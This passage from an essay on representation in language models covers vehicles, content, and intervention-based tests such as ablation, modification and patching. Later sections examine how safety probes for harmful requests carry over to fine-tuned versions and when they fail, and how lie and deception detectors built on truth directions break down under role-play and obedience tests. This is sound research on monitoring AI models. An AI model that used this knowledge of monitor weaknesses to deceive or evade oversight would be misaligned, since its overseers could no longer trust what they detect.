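to the activation at "a". Here *h* is the activation at "dog", *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and *α* is how strongly the head attends from one token to the other. If *h* contains the dog direction *d*, what arrives points along *Wd*, which can be perpendicular to *d*. The rotation from the two-number example can therefore happen inside a single network, on a single sentence, without anyone editing the weights.

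*d* and *Wd* seem more like two vehicles, with the head using one to produce the other, than like one vehicle that has moved. If a researcher put *d* directly at "a", later layers there might well not respond to it. If they responded to *d* and *Wd* in the same way, Shea's criterion would count the two directions as the same vehicle.

The same direction can also represent different things at different tokens. It might represent Rex as a dog at "Rex" and Luna as a dog at "Luna". The token's position helps determine what is represented, much as the position of a church symbol on a map shows where the church is. So if ablating *d* at "dog" in a late layer changes nothing, that doesn't show that the model never used *d*, because the head may already have copied the information to "a".

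### Trajectories of a whole population

So far, we have assumed that a network's activity divides into vehicles. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, doubts that it always divides into parts that hold different contents and pass them on in stages. His main example is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, who showed monkeys a field of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether the monkeys should respond to the main direction of motion or to the main colour, and they answered by looking left or right.

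Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. Mante and colleagues therefore treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a high-dimensional space, and found an axis in that space for each of the four variables. Both motion and colour moved the point, whatever the cue, but only the one that was cued moved it steadily along the choice axis.

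In his 2018 book, Shea found two vehicles in the input to this process, one for the cue and another that varies with both motion and colour. Burnston asks why there aren't three, or a single vehicle with three dimensions. No group of cells carries only one of the contents, and no content is ever present without the others. Burnston proposes instead that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on how the system's activity develops, and these effects help the system perform its task. Distinct vehicles could then involve exactly the same cells.

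Interpretability researchers already accept much of this, since two directions can use all the same units. The axes that Mante and colleagues found are similar to the directions that probes find. Burnston's idea that the vehicle is a path through the space, rather than a position at one moment, is less familiar. For a language model, the closest equivalent is probably how an activation changes from layer to layer, and a latent at one layer would capture only part of that change.

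However, we can test whether a network works in separate stages. Suppressing Haiku's "capital" features weakened the "say Austin" features but barely changed the "Texas" features. This looks more like two separate vehicles feeding into a third than one indivisible path. Burnston's description may fit some of a model's computations better than others.

### The vehicle indeterminacy problem

Burnston, Shea and Egan are all realists about vehicles, though Egan is more sceptical about content. Mace argues that vehicles have an indeterminacy problem of their own. Neuroscientists show that a pattern of brain activity is real, and not an artefact of one instrument, by finding it again on another day, in another animal or with another method. To do this, they need a standard for calling two patterns the same. If the vehicle is a sequence of electrical spikes, it is unclear whether their number, exact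 timing or average rate has to match.

According to Mace, neuroscientists solve this in practice by coarse-graining, or ignoring some of the variation, for example by smoothing a spike train or averaging over a group of animals. They can then find the pattern again and learn what it does. But their success doesn't show that the brain itself uses the coarse-grained pattern, because they may have smoothed away a detail that matters or lumped together several vehicles.

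Neural networks remove one source of difficulty, since researchers can record every activation exactly and run the same input again. But researchers still have to choose a standard of similarity. In their stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues sorted latents with a cosine threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for a model in the Gemma family, which allow similar directions to be up to about 46 and 66 degrees apart, respectively. Random directions in such large spaces are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so even these angles indicate more similarity than chance would usually produce. Still, the number of latents that "reappear" depends on the threshold researchers choose.

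Mace also considers whether we could identify vehicles by their causal powers, and objects that interventions on the brain are too coarse to show exactly what has those powers. This objection is weaker for networks, because a researcher can replace one activation with another and measure how much any later layer changes. The researcher still has to decide how much change is too much for the two activations to count as the same vehicle, but the task can help with that decision, as it did for Shea's device.

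### Using a monitor on the next version

These questions matter in practice when a developer updates a model. Suppose a company monitors its model with a probe that detects harmful requests, then fine-tunes the model. If it keeps the old probe, it is relying on the old direction to respond to the same inputs as before.

Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, can be used to compare two versions of a model. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, in which each latent has one activation per input but a separate direction in each model. It could therefore pair the dog direction (1, 0) with its rotated counterpart (0, 1), a match that comparing cosines would miss. Researchers treat a latent as belonging to only one model if its direction in the other has almost no length. The method assumes that a shared latent is active on the same inputs in both models,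 and it doesn't test whether later layers still use the latent in the same way.

Another option is to apply an SAE from the old version to the new one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reviews mixed results. An SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, against 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version itself. For a small Gemma model, the base SAE reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. A 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues found that old features often remained relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns.

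Tsatsos's own experiment tested probes for harmful requests. The probes learned from four base models to separate safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", from unsafe ones with similar wording. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a model fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.)

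One reason is that a moderate rotation doesn't reduce a probe's separation between the two groups by much. If rotation were the only change, a probe on the reasoning models would have kept 82–86% of the separation, but it kept 88–98%. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in AUC. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models.

Common origin seems to be at least a clue that two vehicles are the same. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study in which directions that detected a hidden trigger worked across models fine-tuned from the same base, but not across different bases. We would expect this if fine-tuning usually changes a model's space only moderately, while separate training runs can arrange their spaces in entirely different ways.

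A reused probe can fail in several ways that these figures don't rule out. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if fine-tuning lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more harmful requests. Training against the probe is even riskier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The type of probe matters too. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), which used probes to predict a model's benchmark results, one type still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final version, whereas another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions.

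Even a probe that keeps its accuracy may not be reading the same vehicle in Shea's sense, because later layers may have stopped using the direction. This matters if the company wants to know whether the model is about to refuse, or why it didn't, but not if it only wants to flag harmful requests, since the direction still carries that information. A reused probe can also repeat its old mistakes. On a separate set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

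If the old probe fails on the new version, the vehicle may still be there, as it was in the rotated network. The company could train a new probe on the new version and intervene along the direction it finds. If this changes the model's answers in the same way as intervening along the old direction did, the vehicle has probably survived and only the monitor needs replacing.

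## Experimental tests of a content claim

Once researchers have settled on a vehicle, they need experiments that could show its proposed content to be wrong. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should prefer "are" to "is", because an English verb agrees with its subject, "keys", and not with the nearest noun, "cabinet". Suppose a direction seems to represent whether the subject is singular or plural. In most sentences the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, so the direction might represent the nearest noun's number instead. *Under the Hood* (2018), an early study of how language models handle agreement, uses the term "attractor" for a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. The two hypotheses make different predictions for sentences with attractors.

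### Harding's framework

Harding divides a network into an encoder, which turns an input into an activation vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into an output. For a direction in layer 9, the encoder is everything up to layer 9 and the decoder is everything after it. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Here the inputs are sentences that stop just before the verb, and an output is better the more probability it gives to the correct verb form. The property being tested is whether the subject is singular or plural. Harding treats the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs as the vehicle, because a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it.

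Harding's three criteria are then that the activations carry information about the property, that the system uses this information to do the task, and that an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. A successful probe is enough for the information criterion, because its average loss on new inputs sets a minimum for the mutual information:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss

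Here *Z* is the property, *h* is the activation and *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before observing *h*. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the subject's number.

The other criteria require interventions. Nobody can directly observe how the decoder reads the subject's number, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. A probe qualifies if it predicts the property well and reads the activation in a way that the decoder plausibly could, for example by taking a weighted sum. Harding then defines three interventions:

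- *Ablate* makes all of these probes less certain about the property. If the system uses the information, its output should get worse.
- *Modify* moves all of their predictions towards a chosen value, such as singular. Anyone who claims to know how the model uses the property should be able to predict the new output.
- *Correct* is a *modify* intervention that moves the predictions towards the true value. If the activation misrepresented the property, the output should improve.

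Harding's control condition also requires each intervention to leave the predictions of probes for every other property almost unchanged. The output must also change in a way that makes sense for the property. If a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%, ablating information about the subject's number should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as a worse output, but it would not be evidence about number.

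Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories and does not claim that they settle which of several contents a state has. The framework also takes the task as given, so it leaves open whether the standard of correctness comes from training, deployment or something else.

### Predictions for the keys and the cabinet

Suppose a network stores the subject's number as *S* and the nearest noun's number as *N*, using 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Later layers give "are" a lead of 3*S* + *N* over "is". After "The keys to the cabinet", the lead is 3 − 1 = 2, and a softmax over the two verbs gives "are" a probability of 88%. A researcher has found a direction that carries one of the two numbers and wants to know which. The table shows the probability of "are".

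| Test on "The keys to the cabinet" | If the direction carries the subject's number | If it carries the nearest noun's number |
|---|---|---|
| Read it with a probe | Plural | Singular |
| *Ablate* | 88% → 27% | 88% → 95% |
| *Modify* to singular | 88% → 2% | No change |
| *Modify* to plural | No change | 88% → 98% |
| *Correct*, in a case where the direction has the wrong value | 2% → 88% | 98% → 88% |

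After "The keys to the cabinets", where both nouns are plural, ablating the direction would lower the probability of "are" on either hypothesis, from 98% to 73% on one and to 95% on the other. With an attractor, the probability would rise on one hypothesis and fall on the other, which is much easier to detect than a difference in the size of the fall.

The last row shows a limit of the framework. If the direction carries the nearest noun's number and wrongly marks "cabinet" as plural, correcting it makes the model slightly worse at choosing the verb, so by Harding's definition the direction hasn't misrepresented anything on this input. To show that it had, the researcher would need a task that depends on the nearest noun, such as answering whether there is one cabinet or several.

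Researchers have run parts of this programme. *Under the Hood* used a probe's gradient to nudge a model's activations towards the true grammatical number. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey, reports that the model's agreement improved, as we would expect if some of its errors came from misrepresenting number. But this only approximated a *correct* intervention, since the method could also change other properties. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) changed a linear encoding of the subject's number in BERT, with predictable effects on the model's choice of verb form. The encoding starts at the subject, ends up at the verb, and spreads across other positions in the middle layers when other words also indicate the number. Ablating it at one position can therefore fail to change the verb form even if the model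 uses the information.

The clearest evidence separating reliance on the subject from reliance on the nearest noun comes from a small transformer described in an appendix to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Its training sentences had up to three attractors, and it chose the right verb at least 99% of the time regardless of how many there were. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. The block would have had little effect on a model that relied on the nearest noun, although such a model would already have failed on sentences with attractors. Larger models learn from ordinary text, where attractors are less common and other cues are available.

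### Deleting the wrong number

Amnesic probing performs its repeated deletions using iterative null-space projection (INLP). Harding regards INLP as an approximation of *ablate* but objects that it includes nothing to satisfy the control condition. If the directions for two properties overlap, deleting one also changes the output of a probe for the other. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions. INLP also removes as much information as it can, whereas *ablate* only has to reduce it, so INLP puts other properties at more risk than necessary.

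The two-number network shows how badly this can go. Write each activation as (*S*, *N*), and suppose that the subject and the nearest noun match in all of the probe's training sentences. The probe can't distinguish the two numbers, so it settles on the direction (1, 1), which combines them. Deleting that direction has these effects:

| Sentence | Activation before | Activation after | Probability of "are" |
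|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinets" | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 98% → 50% |
| "The keys to the cabinet" | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 88% → 88% |

The fall to 50% is what we would expect from ablating the subject's number in a network that used only that number. But the procedure deleted both numbers from the first sentence and neither from the second, so the result doesn't show which number the probe was about. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that this problem is general, because it is hard to train any classifier that doesn't use correlated properties.

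One remedy is to train the probes on sentences where the grammatical numbers of the subject and the nearest noun vary independently. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) did this for the probes they used to check interventions on BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* The sentences resembled "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. One probe measured how completely an intervention had changed the subject's number, and another measured how well it had preserved the nearest noun's. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

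INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the other number. That completeness score means the first probe still gave one answer a probability of about 83% on average, whereas full deletion would have left it at 50%. AlterRep, a method from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), builds on INLP but pushes each activation to the other side of the probes' boundaries instead of deleting information. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preserving the other number. In most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy on verbs from 98.6% to almost zero.

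A *modify* intervention on the subject's number should do this, since the model should then choose the wrong verb nearly every time. But a score of 0.72 means AlterRep also moved the probe for the nearest noun by 28% of the largest possible amount, so it didn't fully meet the control condition either. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same two checks to LLaMA and Pythia models.

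Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion does badly partly because it is meant to produce a state that no sentence would. For example, "boy" has a plural, "boys", but no form without grammatical number. This is a good reason to prefer *modify* to *ablate* when a property has clear alternative values.

Harding suggests building the control condition into the intervention. A researcher would adjust the activation to change the prediction for the subject's number while penalising any change in the predictions for other properties. This protects only the properties the researcher thought to include, and a model may use others that people have no name for.

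### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the network never normally takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input, *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. The input affects the output only through the third.

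Suppose a network's input *x* is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, its three hidden units have values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. A researcher takes a plural input, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and patches in the value from a singular input along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden values become (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, or singular. The patch succeeds even though the direction combines a unit that varies with *x* but has no effect on the output with a second unit that is always 0 without patching.

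Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.

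| What they patched | Reduction in preference | After removing the part that the next weights ignore |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of one feedforward layer | −8% | – |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | – |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole feedforward layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it weakened that answer by almost half. Removing the part of the direction that should have had no influence eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

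Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is causally responsible for the output, and find that it loses 80% of its effect. The supposedly illusory direction loses only 60%, so the check can't identify the right one here. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units makes the two directions swap roles. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

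Wu and colleagues also point out that the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring preferences instead, since several components contribute to the answer and one can matter a lot without changing the answer on its own. For a claim about content, whether the model uses the pathway on ordinary inputs matters more than whether we call the result an illusion. If it doesn't, the patch is poor evidence about what the direction represents when the model reads "The keys to the cabinet".

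*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and tested them on pronouns and agreement, with prompts like "The keys near the cabinet". The pathways were inactive on every unpatched prompt. Switching them off after an intervention showed whether the intervention's success had depended on them.

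Checking whether the patched activation looked natural, by measuring its distance from the nearest natural activations, was little better than guessing at identifying the bad successes, and often worse. Restricting later units to their range on natural inputs worked much better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single units outside that range. It was less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. DAS was especially good at finding the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were visible in single units, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on them.

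Liu and Chen then looked for the problem in models they hadn't altered. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on single units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, they prevented DAS from using either the main patterns of variation or the direction that seemed to carry the subject's number. DAS still found directions that changed the verb, and about 30% of those successes depended on unnatural activity in later layers. These cases are only candidates for hidden pathways, but a researcher who saw only the changed verb would have counted them as evidence about number.

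A simpler safeguard is to patch the whole activation as well. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation moves the answer by 2 and a learned direction moves it by 3, the rest must push it back by about 1, so the direction's larger effect isn't evidence that it isolates the content better. Most of this excess disappeared when only the objective of DAS was changed, from producing the largest effect to matching the network's own. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong either, since even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust had a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

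### What other theories would test

Harding's interventions mostly test whether a vehicle carries the right information and plays the right role. Theories that base content on history, geometry or deployment require further evidence to establish a content claim.

For an etiological theory, we need to know why training kept the direction. A researcher could use saved checkpoints to measure how much the direction lowered the loss on sentences with attractors. After "The keys to the cabinet", ordinary text nearly always continues with a plural verb, so the direction would have lowered the loss there if it carried "plural" and raised it if it carried "singular". The researcher could also train a second model on altered English, in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. If the direction still followed the subject in that model, its usefulness for agreement probably would not explain why training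 kept it.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) comes closest to the checkpoint test. It applies crosscoders to checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each, and uses sets of agreement sentences to trace when the relevant features emerge and whether they last. This can show when a feature emerges, but a feature that appears just as agreement improves need not have been kept for improving it. The difference matters because Ravichander and colleagues found that networks retained the subject's number even when it was useless for their task. A full test would do better to follow the method Rofin and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, which divides up the training gradient.

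A structural theory explains little if the content is just singular or plural, because any two distinct activations can be matched to two values. It is more useful for explaining how the model finds the right noun. In a simple diagram of the sentence's grammar, "are" is one step from "keys" and two steps from "cabinet", and distances between activations might match these distances. Williams holds that such a match grounds content only if the system's success depends on how close the match is. A researcher could therefore move the activation for "cabinet" towards that of the verb by 10%, then 20% and so on, without changing its grammatical number. If the model uses the distances, "is" should become steadily more likely, but if it relies on a separate marker of which noun is the subject, small distortions should make little difference. Existing evidence from bracket models is discouraging,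 since deleting the direction for a similar distance barely affected them.

To test a claim about deployment function, we would keep the weights fixed and change what the model is used for. Suppose the direction carries "singular" after "The keys to the cabinet". One company uses the model to correct grammar, and another uses it to predict the mistakes that hurried writers make. Pushing the direction to plural would improve the output for the first company and might worsen it for the second. The same activation would be an error in the first product and correct in the second. Unlike the other tests, this one reveals nothing new about the network, because its activations and outputs are the same in both products.

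| Theory | Test | Result that favours the subject's number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Read the direction on sentences with attractors | It follows "keys" | Run |
| Functional role | *Modify* the direction and check later uses | The verb changes, and so do pronouns such as "they" | Run for verbs; proposed for several uses together |
| Etiological function | Measure its effect on the loss at each checkpoint, or train on altered English | Training strengthened it because it predicted the right verb despite attractors | Emergence traced; causes of retention proposed |
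| Structural correspondence | Distort the distances between words by degrees | Agreement errors increase with the distortion | Proposed; related deletions run |
| Deployment function | Give the same weights a different job | It contributes to choosing grammatical verbs in the job at hand | Proposed |

### Results that fit more than one theory

Suppose that the direction always tracks the number of the nearest noun, and that later layers use it to choose the verb. We could say that it represents the nearest noun's number and is always right, or that it represents the subject's number and is wrong whenever there is an attractor. Both descriptions predict the same activations and the same output from every intervention. *Correct* seems to support the second, because pushing the direction to plural after "The keys to the cabinet" improves the verb, but this counts as an improvement only because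 the task rewards agreement with the subject.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare cases like this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. On an etiological theory, training history can likewise distinguish a trained network from its chance-built copy, since the two differ in nothing else.

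However, training history doesn't separate producer-based from consumer-based theories. Both are compatible with the direction having tracked the nearest noun, and with this having helped because the nearest noun usually matched the subject. On a producer-based theory, what the direction tracked fixes its content, while on a consumer-based theory, the content depends on what had to be true for later layers to choose the right verb. Examining more checkpoints wouldn't resolve this difference.

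Functional-role, etiological and deployment theories will often assign a direction the same content if developers train the model on grammatical text and people use it to write grammatically. To separate the theories, we would need a direction whose current role differs from the one that training favoured, or a model that people use for something other than what it was trained to do.

If a model's training text contained no attractors, the subject and the nearest noun would always have had the same number. Testing the model on "The keys to the cabinet" would show which noun's number the direction tracks, but nothing in training would have favoured one noun over the other. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated in this way, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

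## Claims that a model represents truth or deception

Truth is especially hard to separate from other properties. The true sentences that a researcher can label with confidence are mostly also widely believed, easy to look up and common in text. Researchers have nevertheless trained probes to tell whether a language model is processing a true sentence or a false one, often in the hope of catching models that lie. The reasoning behind this hope is roughly:

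1. A direction in the model's activations separates true sentences from false ones.
2. The direction therefore represents truth.
3. When a sentence's activation lies far enough along the direction, the model believes the sentence.
4. If the model states something that the direction marks as false, it is lying.
5. If it is lying, it is trying to deceive someone.

### Probes for belief

In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", about half of them true. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the activations of OPT 6.7b, a Facebook language model, whether each statement was true. Each probe learned from five subjects and was fairly accurate on the sixth. Azaria and Mitchell described what they were extracting as the model's belief.

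Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). The table gives the probes' accuracy across three layers. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Training data | Science | Negated science | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other subjects | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
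| Affirmative statements on all subjects, plus negated ones on the other subject | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

A score of 37% is more informative than 50% would have been, because it means the probe often gave a negated sentence the answer that was correct for the sentence without "not". The probe may have been responding to whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do in both versions.

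More negated sentences in the training data would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that any dataset could exclude every rival to truth. Researchers have to leave out statements they can't label, such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". On the statements that remain, *true* nearly coincides with *true and easily verified online* and with *true or believed by most Westerners*, so the disjunction problem arises here too.

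Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels in 2022. Their probe reads the activations for a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and gives each a number *p* between 0 and 1. Training minimises

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is large if the two numbers don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model they tested with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

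But a probe can satisfy this formula without tracking truth. A probe that gives 0.99 to every affirmative sentence and 0.01 to every negated one has a loss of only 0.0001, yet it is right just half the time if half the affirmative sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann got nearly this result when they trained such probes on LLaMA. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide which sentences contained a negation, but the rescaling failed on these sentences.

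A better way of hiding negations might fix that, but coherence would still not distinguish truth from other properties. The probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it isn't, also add up to 1. The probe's outputs don't measure the model's confidence either. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, so training pushes them towards 1 and 0 however uncertain the model is.

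Even a probe that identified truth perfectly might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but they are not the uncle's opinions, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may combine information in a way that the model never does. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude, following Harding, that a representation of truth must be one the model uses.

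### New datasets and interventions

Williams and colleagues credit this criticism with changing the experiments that followed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets to address the failures of generalisation, including affirmative and negated statements about cities. They also asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, moved the activation from the supposed true side to the false side, and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" before and after.

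This directly tests whether the model uses the direction, which measuring accuracy cannot do. The test is narrow, though, because the prompt asks the model to judge whether a statement is true. A direction could control that judgment but have little influence when the model recommends a train to someone going to Paris. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction for affirmative statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones. One of their hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement, with no single truth feature.

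Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then set out four criteria for a representation to count as belief-like.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its verdicts are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers | It does no better than chance on well-known capitals |
| Coherence | Its verdicts are consistent across negations, combinations and rephrasings | It accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" and rejects "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
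| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works on different subjects | It works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities |
| Use | The model relies on it as one would rely on a belief | Marking "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false never affects what the model recommends for rain |

A representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein say Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong is redundant here, since anything that marks sentences as true could mark the wrong ones.

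Use is the hardest criterion to test because the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is using it for. True beliefs, for example, help a speaker mislead as well as inform. By contrast, changing a subject from plural to singular should simply change the verb.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare testing for accuracy to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we have to begin by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. This assumption is sensible, but if the model's beliefs about every test sentence are true, the results can't distinguish a direction for *what is true* from one for *what the model believes*. To separate them, we need a case where the model has a false belief, and evidence of that belief that doesn't come from the probe.

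### Propositions and attitudes

A model can also represent a proposition without believing it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes toward propositions. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if we know which proposition it represents, the model might believe it, want it to be true, assign it some probability or merely suppose it.

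The Golden Gate Bridge direction represents at most a concept. A truth direction would instead mark the model's attitude to a proposition, such as that Paris is in France. The truth direction carries no information about Paris or France, so something else in the activations must represent the proposition itself.

A direction might mark a statement as true even when the model does not believe it. If we tell a model to imagine that Paris is in Spain and ask which country's laws apply there, the direction might mark "Paris is in Spain" as true, and the model might use this to answer "Spain". We would not conclude that the model believes that Paris is in Spain. To show that the direction marks belief, we would want it to respond differently to what the model accepts and what it only supposes.

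Chalmers also distinguishes judgements, which are active at a particular moment, from beliefs that a person keeps while asleep. He suggests that a network's activations would encode judgements and its weights would encode beliefs. A probe reads activations, so it can at best show a judgement about the text at hand. Goldstein and Levinstein add that beliefs require dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They find the behaviour of language models in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions.

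### Role-play and obedience

Most recent probes target lying or deception directly. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on factual statements preceded by instructions to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code had set the alarm threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, the detection rate on one role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%. For their own probe, Did-You-Lie, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer.

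Role-play makes it harder to say what a model believes. A language model can answer as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and a truth direction might track either the beliefs of the character or those of the ordinary assistant. To find out which, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them in character as one of 15 such personas. They defined a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

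In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the persona's prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both came after the persona's prompt. A separate test checked whether the probe ranked a correct answer that broke an instruction above a wrong answer that obeyed it. For example, when the model was told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUC for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranked every pair backwards.

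| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, including negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

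The first three probes nearly always gave the higher score to the false answer that did what the user asked. In ordinary use, a false answer usually fails to do what the user asked, so a direction for obedience can be mistaken for one for truth. The brackets separate the two, much as "The keys to the cabinet" separates the subject's number from the nearest noun's.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because its training data already contrasted truth with obedience. Its score of 0.976 under the persona's prompt is better evidence. Something other than truth or obedience could still explain a probe's scores. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the brackets test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

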